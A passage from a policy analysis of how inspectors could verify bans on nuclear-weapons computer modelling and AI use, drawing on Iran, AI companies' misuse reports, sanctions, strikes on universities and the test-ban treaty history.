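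Publications are still useful for following up a lead. If a stolen document names a project, inspectors can look for papers by the people who worked on it and ask about any gaps. A sudden lack of papers can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb.

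### People and institutions

A weapons programme needs specialists, who are scarcer than computers. During the war of June 2025, Israel killed Iranian scientists and published a list of eleven whom it described as senior figures in Iran's nuclear weapons project. The Institute for Science and International Security examined their careers and found that at least three were experts in nuclear coding or simulation relevant to weapons. All eleven had worked at or had links with SPND, the defence research organisation that succeeded the Amad Plan, and nine had worked on the plan itself. Ten had also held university posts, five at Shahid Beheshti University.

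The overlap with SPND is much greater than chance would produce. Together with the archive, it is strong evidence that several of these people once did weapons work, but weaker evidence of what they were doing in 2025. Their average age was 60, so they had gained much of their experience by the time the Amad Plan ended in 2003. The list came from the military that had just killed the people on it, and some of the more recent details come from another Washington think tank, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which cites unnamed Western government sources.

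The institute also looked at eight other people whom Iranian media had reported killed. It found no public evidence linking any of them to SPND or the Amad Plan. One was a young AI specialist who may have died only because a building across the road exploded.

Staffing can show that a team has stayed together after its organisation has officially closed. The IAEA's 2011 report traced Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who ran the Amad Plan, through a series of successor organisations, including SPND. This continuity was a good reason to keep asking questions, but an inspector who judged only by the organisation chart would have thought the programme more coherent than it was. The agency concluded in 2015 that the activities after 2003 "were not part of a coordinated effort", even though Fakhrizadeh had stayed in charge of the staff.

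Inspectors also cannot treat a link with a military institution as proof of undeclared work. An Iranian defence ministry spokesman said in 2024 that SPND had contracts with 100 universities and 1,200 technology companies. If inspectors suspected everyone who worked at those places, they would be suspecting a large share of the country's scientists.

The killings make this kind of evidence harder to collect. An agreement could require a state to name the staff of its sensitive laboratories and let inspectors interview them, but Iran would now expect such a list to reach Israel. The eleven dead were also possible witnesses for the IAEA, which based its findings partly on conversations with people who had done the work.

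AI could further weaken staffing evidence. Secret programmes have had to ask outsiders for help, as in the reported approach to Shahid Beheshti University in 2005. Gorwitz and colleagues describe another example, a document published by *The Times* in 2009 that contained a plan to hire graduate students temporarily for calculations whose purpose they might not fully understand. Any student hired this way might talk, but a language model can now do some of the programming, so fewer people need to be told anything. If the model runs on a company's service, however, the company becomes a possible witness.

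### What AI companies can see

In the past, governments, UN panels and outside investigators pieced together weapons work from recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic points out in its September 2026 report that an AI company can sometimes see the work as it happens. Besides the Yemen group, the report describes three weapons-related cases in China and two in Russia, none of them nuclear.

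One of the Chinese cases shows how much an account can reveal. A user was building software to plan radar jamming and attacks on air defences, then changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and air bases. Information from the account and its conversations linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. An inspector who had only the finished program might have taken it for a training exercise, but Anthropic could see the order of the user's requests and what the user had said they were for.

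But the same user ran a second model on an internal network that Anthropic couldn't monitor, and connected the software to it. In another case, the company suspected that a user worked for a Chinese defence manufacturer but couldn't identify the organisation. In a third, a Russian buyer was ordering equipment for military customers, and each request looked ordinary by itself. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how often such work occurs, and the number of cases it missed is unknown.

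The company's aims also differ from an inspector's. When Anthropic finds weapons work, it bans the accounts. This is the right response for a company, but it alerts the users and stops the company from recording what they do next on those accounts. In a biological case in the same report, the operator of a banned service was back within days. Companies can't reasonably keep helping a weapons project so that inspectors can watch it, but they could preserve all the records before closing the account.

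The table shows who may hold evidence, depending on where the work runs.

| Where the work runs | Who may have a record of it | What an inspector could do |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company's own service | The company, unless it has agreed not to keep the customer's data | Ask the company or its government |
| An open-weight model on rented foreign servers | The user; the server company may know only who paid and how much computing they used | Ask the server company to identify the customer |
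| A cloud inside the suspected state | A provider that answers to that state | Demand the logs under the agreement and look for gaps |
| The user's own computers, offline, with or without an AI model | The user, if anyone | Find the computers or somebody who has worked with them |

A domestic cloud is slightly better for inspectors than an offline computer, because a big provider usually keeps logs for billing and maintenance, and its staff may remember a customer. But the state can order the provider to delete the logs or say nothing.

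A state that runs open-weight models offline gives up some capability, but probably not enough to deter it. In its tests of targeting and weapons software, Anthropic found that the Chinese open-weight models typically performed between its Sonnet and Mythos-class models. A careful weapons team would accept a somewhat worse assistant in exchange for privacy. Company monitoring is therefore most likely to catch people who are in a hurry or think their work looks innocent.

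Hamdi Malik of the Washington Institute suggests that reports of Iranians misusing Claude indicate what Iran may be doing with open-weight models. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody outside Iran appears to have published direct evidence of it. The lack of evidence is not reassuring, because outsiders would not be able to see a model being used offline.

### Could inspectors use a company's report?

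If an AI company found an account that seemed to belong to a nuclear weapons team, the IAEA could probably accept a report about it. The agency already buys commercial satellite images and reads published research, and it has interviewed a member of the smuggling network that supplied Iran. Manufacturers also tell it about suspicious purchase enquiries through an outreach programme, with their governments' agreement. The agency's mandate is less certain if the report concerns calculations but no nuclear material, which is another reason for the agreement to cover computing explicitly.

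The company may have more trouble sending the report. European data protection law restricts transfers of personal data to international organisations as well as to foreign countries. American law limits what communications services may disclose without a warrant or the user's consent, and it isn't clear how far those limits apply to conversations with an AI model. If the conversation contains real weapons information, the company could also break secrecy or export-control laws by sending it to an international staff in Vienna. Lawyers in each country need to answer these questions before a case arises.

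The simplest legal route is for the company to tell its own government, which can pass the information to the IAEA as it would any other intelligence. Anthropic already shares such findings with public-sector partners. But the government would decide what to pass on, and the accused state would see the evidence as another accusation from a rival. If American officials gave the IAEA an American company's evidence against Iran, Tehran would probably call it a forgery, as it did with the documents.

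A direct channel would be better, under rules the parties agree on in advance. The host country could pass a law letting a company send the IAEA a short notice with the account's dates, approximate location and type of activity. The company would keep the full conversations until a few cleared experts could examine them. The consent clause suggested earlier would help with accounts that investigators could trace to the suspected state.

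Even with a lawful channel, the IAEA shouldn't rely on the company's report alone. A hostile intelligence service could open an account under a false name, pose as an Iranian physicist and ask incriminating questions. The IAEA would need to know how the company had identified the user and what other explanations it had considered, just as it asked the member state that supplied the thousand pages about its forensic tests and underlying sources. The accused state should also have a chance to answer.

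### Why most alarms would be false

Somebody could turn any of these sources into a screen, for example by having an AI model read every Iranian physics paper. The trouble is that weapons teams are rare. Suppose a country has 10,000 research groups, of which 10 do weapons work. A screen catches 90 per cent of the weapons groups and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others:

true alarms = 0.90 × 10 = 9

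false alarms = 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500

Fewer than 2 per cent of the groups the screen flags do weapons work, so inspectors would have to investigate about 56 groups to find each one that does. The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications worldwide last year, so 500 wasted investigations in one country would be a serious burden. The consequences for scientists would be worse, because if the list leaked in Iran, people in hundreds of innocent groups would have reason to fear for their lives.

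A second source helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose inspectors check staff links as accurately as they check publications, and pursue only groups flagged by both checks. They would keep about 8 of the 9 real groups and only 25 of the 500 innocent ones. The table shows the effect of adding sources.

| Evidence required | Weapons groups flagged | Innocent groups flagged | Chance that a flagged group does weapons work |
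|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| Two independent sources | 8 | 25 | 24% |
| Three independent sources | 7 | 1 | 85% |
| Two overlapping sources | 8 | 250 | 3% |

In the last row, the second source adds almost nothing because it also flags half of the innocent groups flagged by the first. The two overlap because they respond to the same thing. For instance, a professor of nuclear engineering at a university with military contracts will tend to have both papers and colleagues that look suspicious.

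The evidence on Iran overlaps in this way. The same institute produced the survey of papers and the analysis of the dead scientists, and two of the eleven scientists co-wrote a paper that the survey cites as relevant to weapons. Another co-wrote a paper that the survey lists as an example of commercial use. Albright thought the US intelligence assessment might have been based partly on the same kind of modelling work. Anyone who counted the survey, the analysis and the assessment as three separate confirmations would be much too confident. Before combining reports, inspectors should trace each one back to its original observer or author.

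Inspectors would also do better to start with a specific lead than to screen the whole country. Suppose a stolen document points to one university network with 200 research groups, including 8 of the country's 10 weapons groups. The original screen, applied only to that network, would flag about 7 of the 8 weapons groups and 10 innocent ones, and inspectors could reasonably ask for access to all 17. They would miss the two weapons groups outside the network, and if the document were a forgery, they would be looking in the wrong place.

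These percentages are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them for real weapons programmes. They also apply only if every weapons group has the same chance of being noticed. A small team that published nothing, recruited people without a known weapons background and ran an open-weight model offline could evade all of these screens. Inspectors would then have to rely on someone on the team coming forward.

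## Judging a suspected breach and responding to it

When inspectors get a lead from a defector, an AI company or a stolen document, somebody has to judge whether it points to a breach. The usual steps are to request clarification, get access, assess the evidence, make a formal finding and respond. The IAEA recently went through all of these steps with Iran over uranium. The closest case involving computer modelling was handled in private and ended without a verdict.

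### A uranium case and a modelling case

The uranium case began in 2019, when the IAEA asked Iran about possible undeclared work. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors had found the man-made uranium particles mentioned earlier at three places, and that a fourth, Lavisan-Shian, had been extensively cleaned. Iran replied that its security authorities had found signs that the contamination involved sabotage.

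On 12 June 2025, in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had repeatedly failed to cooperate since 2019. The Board did not find that Iran was building a weapon. The agency had concluded that the places it had asked about belonged to a programme that ran until the early 2000s, so the Board acted six years after the first questions and some twenty years after the work. Israel attacked Iran the day after the Board's finding.

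The modelling case began around March 2024, when American and Israeli intelligence learned that Iranian scientists were doing computer modelling and metals research that might help them develop a weapon. The purpose of the modelling was unclear. Some officials found it worrying and others called it a "blip", according to Axios' *U.S. and Israel assessing new intelligence about Iran nuclear models* (2024). The United States privately warned Iran, directly and through a third country. Iran explained the activities and denied working on a weapon. Its answer, along with other intelligence, eased some of the concern, American and Israeli officials said in Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

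The quiet exchange let Iran answer without public embarrassment, and it took months instead of years. But neither Washington nor Tehran has published the evidence or Iran's explanation, so outsiders still can't tell whether the explanation was a good one. FDD's *Washington Warns Iran over Alleged Nuclear Weapons Work* (2024), from a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, pointed out that the IAEA could also have questioned Tehran, but no public finding followed.

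### What changes when the evidence is software

When inspectors request clarification, they alert the state to their interest. With uranium this usually does little harm. Acton (2015), in *Iran Ain't Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal*, pointed out that Iran had tried to clean the Kalaye Electric workshop and Syria the site of its bombed reactor, but the IAEA still found nuclear material at both. Acton expected a perfect clean-up, if it was possible at all, to take many months. Lavisan-Shian suggests that a state can remove more of the evidence if it is willing to clean thoroughly enough, but the work takes time and satellites may see it.

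An engineer can delete a file or move it to another country in minutes. The IAEA should therefore change the order of its work in computing cases by collecting whatever it can from cloud and AI companies before it sends the state the notice that starts the duty to preserve files.

Inspectors would also need a different kind of access. They visit buildings to look for uranium because traces of it stay where somebody handled it, but a program may never have been in the building that the tip named. They would probably learn more from backup tapes, login accounts and the people who used them than from the room. To make inspections less intrusive, CSET's *AI Verification* proposes software inspections of limited scope, in which a third party checks whether a system contains any AI that could control certain functions. That might suit a missile's control system, but it would not show what a physicist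 had calculated last month.

Inspectors can verify that a given disk is blank, but not that a state has deleted every copy of a model. A staff member may have kept a copy on a laptop, or an automatic backup may have made one. The state can also destroy a model in front of inspectors while deliberately keeping a duplicate elsewhere.

Files are harder to authenticate than uranium particles. Several laboratories can analyse a uranium sample and agree on what it contains, though Iran's sabotage claim shows that they can't settle who put it there. With a file, they can confirm only that they all have the same one. Somebody could have written it last week and dated it 2019. Inspectors need evidence that ties the file to a person and a time, such as a provider's login records or a colleague's message mentioning the results. Without that, the IAEA would have trouble answering a state that called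 the file a forgery, as Iran did with the earlier documents.

### How sure inspectors need to be

The Board's June 2025 resolution also found, in wording taken from the safeguards agreement, that the agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. This wording puts the burden of proof on the state. Iran had promised to account for all its material and hadn't done so, and the Board could act on that failure without knowing what had happened to the rest.

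That standard is fair for uranium because the state has to keep an inventory of it. It would be absurd for software because no agency can verify that nobody in Brazil or Canada has simulated a bomb, so every country would be in breach from the first day. A finding on computing has to rest on positive evidence, such as a recovered program, a false declaration, or a refusal to hand over records that the agreement covers. A refusal is the easiest of these to prove, and it resembles the failure for which the Board faulted Iran.

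The proof that a government needs should also depend on what it means to do. Let *p* be the chance that the state is guilty, *W* the harm from acting against an innocent state, and *M* the harm from failing to act against a guilty one. Acting does less expected harm than waiting if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

Suppose that *M* is 20 on some scale. Asking an innocent state for a set of logs does it little harm, say 1, so inspectors can ask when the chance of guilt is above about 5 per cent (1 ÷ 21). If broad sanctions against an innocent state would do harm of 20, governments should be at least 50 per cent sure of guilt before imposing them. If bombing a university there would do harm of 180, they should be at least 90 per cent sure. The numbers are invented, and governments would argue about all of them, but they illustrate why one standard of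 proof for the whole process would be a mistake. It would either be so strict that inspectors couldn't ask questions or so loose that governments would punish a lot of innocent people.

### Proving the negative

Even a clean inspection record leaves doubt, because inspectors can't show that nothing forbidden happened anywhere. Daley (2026) makes this argument about limits on large AI training runs in *Proving the Negative*, but it applies to any promise not to do something. Instruments have detection limits and inspectors visit only some places, so a government has to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

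Daley's main example is the nuclear test ban that the United States and the Soviet Union almost agreed on in 1963. Seismometers couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three.

The two sides had even misunderstood each other about the number of inspections. In late 1962 the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviet side came away believing that Washington would accept two to four inspections, but Dean maintained that the figure was eight to ten, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer when he agreed to two or three. He withdrew even those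 in July 1963, and the treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but still allowed underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

Neither number had much scientific basis, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that seismometers record 70 ambiguous events in a year, that 5 of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits would catch at least one test about 20 per cent of the time, and seven would do so about 42 per cent of the time. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious events, but even seven visits could miss every test. *The Harvard Crimson* pointed out at the time, in *Towards a Test Ban*, that by asking for only seven, Washington had tacitly admitted that a small number would be enough.

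Opponents of a ban could also point out that a state might evade it by setting off a test in a large underground cavity, which would muffle the explosion. Daley explains that this was physically possible but that its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose assumptions that favoured a cheating state, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be to hide a test this way.

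A computing clause would be even more open to this tactic, since critics need only describe a physicist with a laptop in a cellar, whom inspectors could indeed miss. Negotiators should therefore say in advance what they expect to catch, such as a team of twenty working for a year at a known institution. Critics could then debate whether that target is worth having, which would be more useful than debating whether the clause is perfect.

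Daley also describes a vicious circle. A state that fears spying gives inspectors less data, which leaves more doubt, so the other side demands more access and the first state becomes more afraid. Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected state can see exactly what data leaves the building. This would help with declared computers, but it would help much less when the suspicion is about an undeclared one, because the inspectors don't yet know which data they need.

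### Catching a violation in time

Since certainty is out of reach, American officials have generally used a more practical standard. During the debate on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, a deputy director of the CIA told senators that the United States wanted to know that the other side had not exceeded the limits in a militarily significant way and, if it had, "to detect such violations in time to respond as necessary" (*DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*). The introduction to a 1985 book by Allan Krass on how much verification is enough raises the same question about significance, and adds that arguments over verification often hide a disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all.

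A missile beyond the permitted number is significant if it changes what a state could do in a war. A bomb simulation has no battlefield effect by itself, but it shortens the remaining work of developing a weapon, so its significance depends on how much else the state has already done.

The time available to respond to a breach depends partly on how close the country is to having weapons-grade material. Suppose scientists in two countries have finished the same simulation. The first country has no enrichment plant and would need years to build one, so even if inspectors find the program a year late, there is still time to respond. The second has a large stock of highly enriched uranium, and the same discovery might come too late for anything except an emergency response. Axios reported that in 2024 American and Israeli intelligence thought Iran could bring its stock to weapons grade within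 several weeks. Under the 2015 deal, the shortest route from a contested request for access to restored sanctions took 54 days, with 24 for access and 30 for the Security Council.

Daley warns that catching a forbidden AI model after somebody has trained and copied it "provides information, not a warning". The same is partly true of discovering a weapons simulation after it has been run. Governments can ship surplus uranium abroad or dilute it, but nobody can make scientists forget a result, and deleting their files may only inconvenience them. However, a simulation is one step towards a bomb, whereas a trained AI model may already be the dangerous product, so a government that learns of a simulation can still respond by watching the remaining steps.

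A response can also try to win back the lost time. If specialists judge that forbidden modelling saved a state three months, the agreement could require the state to give up enough centrifuges or enriched uranium to add three months to the rest of its path to a weapon. The estimate would be rough, and the state would dispute it. But this remedy would at least address the harm, which an order to delete the program would not. It works only while the state has material to give up and inspectors know where that material is.

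### Sanctions and lesser responses

The mechanism for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, which diplomats call snapback, shows how a strong response works. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal let any participant notify the Council of "significant non-performance" (UN News, 2025). The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted otherwise. Britain, France and the United States could each veto a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, so Russia and China couldn't block their return.

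Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, in a letter that their UN envoys passed on (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025*, 2025). They had referred Iran to the nuclear deal's dispute procedure in January 2020, which led to more than five years of meetings. On 26 September the Security Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay by nine votes to four, with two abstentions. Russia's envoy said "there will be no snapback" and Iran's foreign minister called the sanctions' return legally void (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2025). The measures took effect on 28 September. They included renewed bans on enrichment and missile development (Arms Control Today, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, 2025).

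Nearly all the grounds the European ministers cited were counts or measurements. Iran held 8,413 kilograms of enriched uranium against a limit of 300. It had also held 132.7 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors use, against a limit of 130. The ministers included this 2 per cent excess but left out computer modelling, although the American and Israeli suspicions about it had been public for more than a year. They noted that their list was incomplete. They may have thought the modelling evidence weak or too secret to use, or they may not have needed it.

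A modelling violation alone could probably have justified the sanctions legally, because Section T was one of Iran's commitments and the resolution didn't define "significant". Justifying them politically would have been much harder, because other governments have to be willing to enforce sanctions, and Russia and China rejected these even though the case against Iran included tonnes of uranium. A modelling violation alone should trigger the full sanctions only if the evidence ties it to a decision by the state to build a weapon.

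Inspectors can also lose access when governments respond to a breach. After the Board censured Iran in June 2024, Iran installed more advanced centrifuges at Fordow. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites when the Board passed another resolution in November 2025. Governments should still respond to violations, but they should have milder options than one that ends cooperation. Daley suggests steps such as closer inspection or suspending trade benefits. The scale below illustrates how a computing clause might use them.

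| What inspectors can show | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in the logs that may have an innocent cause | None yet | Questions, interviews and a short deadline |
| A refusal of access, or deletions after the IAEA's notice | Failure to cooperate | Report to the Board, more inspections, a pause in further sanctions relief |
| A bomb simulation by a group with no proven state backing | Breach of the ban | The state closes the project and opens its records; suppliers stop selling to the institution |
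| A bomb simulation that a state body ordered | Serious breach | Tighter limits on material, loss of some sanctions relief |
| The same, with nuclear material missing | Probable weapons programme | Full return of sanctions |

A new agreement would need its own mechanism, because the 2015 one has already been used, and Iran and Russia say that the resolution behind it expired in October 2025.

### The strikes on Iranian universities

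By contrast, Iranian computing sites were attacked in 2026 without any inspection or finding. *IDF says it hit Tehran university site* (Fabian, 2026) reports that the Israeli military announced a strike on 21 March on a site at Malek Ashtar University in Tehran. The military said Iran's military industries used the site to develop components for nuclear weapons. The university belongs to Iran's defence ministry and is under Western sanctions over nuclear and missile work. Those links are well documented, but Israel's more specific claim about components is unconfirmed, and Iran denies seeking nuclear weapons.

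Sharif University is a less clear case. Early on 6 April a strike hit its information and communication technology centre. In an open letter, the university's president blamed the United States and Israel and said the attack had destroyed servers and decades of research data (Sharif University of Technology, 2026). An economics professor told visiting Associated Press reporters that all the university's web services were down and called Sharif "a purely academic institution", according to Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran's Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026). Iranian state media reported that the data centre supported the country's AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026).

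The Boston Globe reported in *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* that neither the United States nor Israel took credit for the Sharif strike. Israel had said in general terms that it would attack military infrastructure inside Iranian universities. Nobody has publicly given a reason for hitting the data centre or alleged that it ran weapons calculations. There are signs of military work elsewhere on the campus. A student newsletter at another university said that the parts under attack did drone research. Ramezani (2026), in *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets*, lists among the destroyed buildings an institute under US sanctions for alleged drone links. The data centre may have been the target or may just have been near it.

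Under the laws of war, a civilian building can lose its protection if armed forces use it for military action. Even then, an attacker may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain. Ramezani also quotes a rule that an attacker who is in doubt must presume a school to be civilian. That wording comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that the United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified, so lawyers may disagree about how far it binds them. Ramezani's stronger objection is that the intelligence behind such strikes is neither public nor open to challenge. A cybersecurity specialist quoted in the Globe's report thought Sharif probably had some military role, but added that in Iran "everything has a dual-use function". If so, accepting dual use as grounds for attack would make nearly any Iranian campus a target.

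Press TV, an Iranian state outlet, reported in *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026) that by July a science ministry official put the damage at about $1.9 billion across 44 scientific and higher education centres. Iran also struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), and its Revolutionary Guard threatened American and Israeli universities in the region.

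### Would naming a computer protect it?

An agreement that names university computers could let their owners clear themselves of suspicion. If Sharif's data centre had been open to inspectors, a suspicious government could have asked for a visit, and would have had to explain why it bombed the building instead. Inspectors might have said publicly that they had found nothing or that Iran had refused them access, and either statement would have been more useful than the current lack of one.

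Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in June 2025, although Iran had declared both plants and IAEA inspectors visited them regularly. Inspection can influence a government that is undecided about the facts, but it does little to restrain one that has decided to destroy a site's capabilities, whatever their present use.

A declaration also reveals a site's location and suggests that the site is suspect, and that label can remain after the site's use has changed. On the first day of the 2026 war, a missile destroyed a primary school in Minab, killing 168 people, most of them children, according to Iranian authorities. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) cite a *Military Times* investigation, which found that the likely cause was old data that still classified the site as a military compound. A university department that stopped sensitive research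 ten years ago could face the same danger if nobody removed it from a list.

But leaving Sharif off an arms control list didn't protect it. The university was already under American, European and British sanctions, and foreign intelligence agencies know where Iran's big universities are. They would learn little about Sharif from a declaration, but might learn a great deal about a small computer room they had never noticed.

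Naming large academic computing centres would probably do them slightly more good than harm, as long as the list doesn't single them out. The nationwide one-megawatt threshold suggested earlier would help because it also covers companies and weather services, so being listed wouldn't suggest a link to weapons. The threshold would also exclude most small computer rooms. The IAEA should keep the addresses confidential, and entries for sensitive projects should lapse unless somebody renews them.

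The parties could also promise not to attack anything on the list. India and Pakistan signed such an agreement for their nuclear installations in 1988 and exchange lists every January. A promise between the United States and Iran would not bind Israel, which would have to make its own.

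## Applying the rules to states that already have nuclear weapons

A ban on simulating nuclear explosives makes sense for Iran because Iran has promised never to build them. The five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises have made no such promise. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Weapons laboratories in nuclear-armed states routinely simulate warheads and keep the results secret. Governments that have stopped test explosions also rely heavily on simulation to check that their existing warheads would still work. Negotiators could ask these states to limit this work or disclose some of it, but they would have little hope of banning it.

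### What simulation does for an ageing warhead

The United States carried out its last test explosion in September 1992, and its warheads have kept ageing. Laboratory staff take a few of them apart, look for deterioration and test the parts that contain no nuclear material. If they find a change, they use simulations to estimate whether it matters. They check the simulation programs against measurements from old test explosions.

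Some states have far more measurements from nuclear tests than others. The United States carried out more than a thousand tests and China 45. AI surrogates don't remove the disadvantage of having less test data, since they also need to be checked against real data.

Scientists have disagreed about how much simulation is needed to keep warheads reliable. *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a history of the test-ban talks by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, cites the former American weapon designer Richard Garwin. He said in 1993 that sampling warheads, testing their non-nuclear parts and remanufacturing them could keep the American stockpile reliable for decades. Sergei Kortunov, a Russian foreign ministry official, said much the same about Russia's stockpile. Other American scientists agreed that this cheaper approach, which included some simulation, would be enough, but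 only if the government didn't change its warhead designs.

Governments sometimes modify their existing nuclear weapons. By 1997, the United States had modified a bomb to penetrate the ground and deployed it without a nuclear test. More recently, the US National Nuclear Security Administration has said that the main nuclear parts of the planned W93 warhead will draw on designs the country has already deployed or tested. A laboratory can therefore produce something new without a nuclear test, although it has reason to stay close to what it has tested. An agreement that allowed maintenance and banned new designs would have to separate two kinds of work that the same people do on the same computers.

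### India's attempt to bring simulation into the test ban

Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from 1994 to 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva where any member can block agreement. They argued about whether the treaty should stop weapons development as well as explosions, and India wanted it to stop both.

In January 1996 India told the conference that the partial test ban of 1963 had driven testing underground, and that it did not want the new treaty to drive testing into laboratories. *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Mistry 1998) quotes India's fullest statement of this concern, from 20 August, which warned that "advanced computer simulation using extensive data relating to previous explosive testing" would help produce a fourth generation of nuclear weapons. India proposed dropping the word "explosion" from the ban to address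 this, according to Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*. The Acronym Institute records that Indonesia had earlier challenged the same word.

John Holum, who ran the US arms control agency, replied that maintaining existing designs was "a far cry from the confident development of new ones". He named several weapons that nobody could pursue confidently without tests, including an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. India also wanted the test ban tied to a timetable for disarmament, and Holum warned that this could cause both to fail. The Acronym Institute reports that the Western nuclear powers otherwise barely engaged with attempts to strengthen the preamble against new weapons, because they thought India was preparing an excuse not to sign. The only part of India's January wording that survived was a provision that review conferences should consider whether the treaty was achieving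 the aims in its preamble.

The nuclear powers had a serious argument about verification. Seismometers can detect an underground explosion from far away, but no instrument can detect a calculation that way. Mistry judged that a ban on laboratory testing would be hard to verify even with intrusive inspections. India accepted that verification would be hard but said in March 1996 that the limits of verification technology should not narrow the ban. The negotiators took the opposite view on a related proposal to ban preparations for a test, which they rejected as unnecessary, too difficult to define, and too complicated and costly to verify, according to *Article I*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the US government's analysis of the treaty. The United States also wanted to stay ready to resume testing if it left the treaty.

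But allowing simulation also helped win support for the ban. The nuclear powers had spent months disagreeing over how large an explosion the treaty should still allow. The United States wanted a limit equivalent to 1.8 kilograms of conventional explosive, Britain 40 to 50 kilograms, Russia up to 10 tons and France reportedly 100 to 300 tons, according to the Acronym Institute. In August 1995 President Clinton proposed allowing none and promised the American laboratories a large programme of simulation and experiments in compensation. France said the six tests it carried out in 1995 and 1996 had let it calibrate its own simulations, so it could give up the threshold it had wanted. Banning simulation as well would have removed what persuaded the laboratories to accept the end of testing.

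India blocked the treaty in Geneva, so its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. In the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996), India's ambassador said that nearly every non-aligned country in the debate had also objected that the treaty allowed non-explosive testing. Some officials from the nuclear powers called such criticism self-serving, with some justification, since India was protecting its own option to build weapons and carried out tests in May 1998. But India had read the treaty correctly. According to the US analysis, the treaty allows computer modelling, and even the design and development of nuclear weapons, as long as nobody sets off a nuclear explosion.

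The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it and several have refused. Its history still suggests that nuclear-armed states would ask how a ban on using AI in warhead work could be verified, and that their laboratories would ask what they would get in return for accepting it.

### American supercomputers in Russian laboratories

Of the five nuclear powers, Russia had the most difficulty accepting a complete ban on explosions. At summits in October 1995 and April 1996, President Clinton reassured President Yeltsin about technical assistance, and Russia then agreed to the ban. The Acronym Institute reports that Russia thought the promise included supercomputers.

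Washington then held back the export licences. *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*, by the Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks sales useful for weapons, describes two of the computers. One was a Convex machine rated at 4,564 MTOPS, the measure used in export rules at the time. The other was an IBM machine rated at 780 MTOPS, meant for Arzamas-16, the closed laboratory where Russia built its first atomic bomb. The buyers said they wanted the computers for environmental modelling and nuclear safety.

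Two companies supplied the laboratories anyway. In September 1996, Silicon Graphics shipped four supercomputers without a licence to Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's other main weapons laboratory, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*. IBM's Moscow subsidiary sold 17 computers to Arzamas-16. *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998) reported from court papers that the subsidiary had told IBM headquarters the computers were for oil-field research. Russian officials said the IBM system had ten times the computing power of anything they had used before, according to Arms Control Association reporting from the time. Both companies later pleaded guilty to export offences. The sales helped persuade Congress to require the visits to exported computers described earlier.

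Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, was more candid than the sellers about the purpose of the IBM computers. In January 1997 he said they would help keep Russia's weapons safe and reliable. The United States gave the same reason for its own simulations, so it was objecting to a purpose it considered lawful at home. American critics feared that Russia would improve its weapons as well as maintain them, and Mikhailov's statement could not rule that out.

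Russia refused to send the computers back. The two governments eventually agreed to move 16 of them from the weapons laboratory to a civilian "open computing center", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*. The settlement was sensible because visitors could check where the computers were and who was allowed to use them without reading any weapons code. It worked because such computers were rare and Russia couldn't easily replace them. An ordinary laptop now outperforms the Convex machine, so moving a particular computer would achieve much less today.

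### AI at the weapons laboratories today

Three American laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and engineer nuclear weapons. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from all three. OpenAI said the work would include reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. Later that year Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network. The announced purpose is so broad that an outsider can't tell whether staff use the model to write warhead simulations, study how to detect smuggled uranium, or both.

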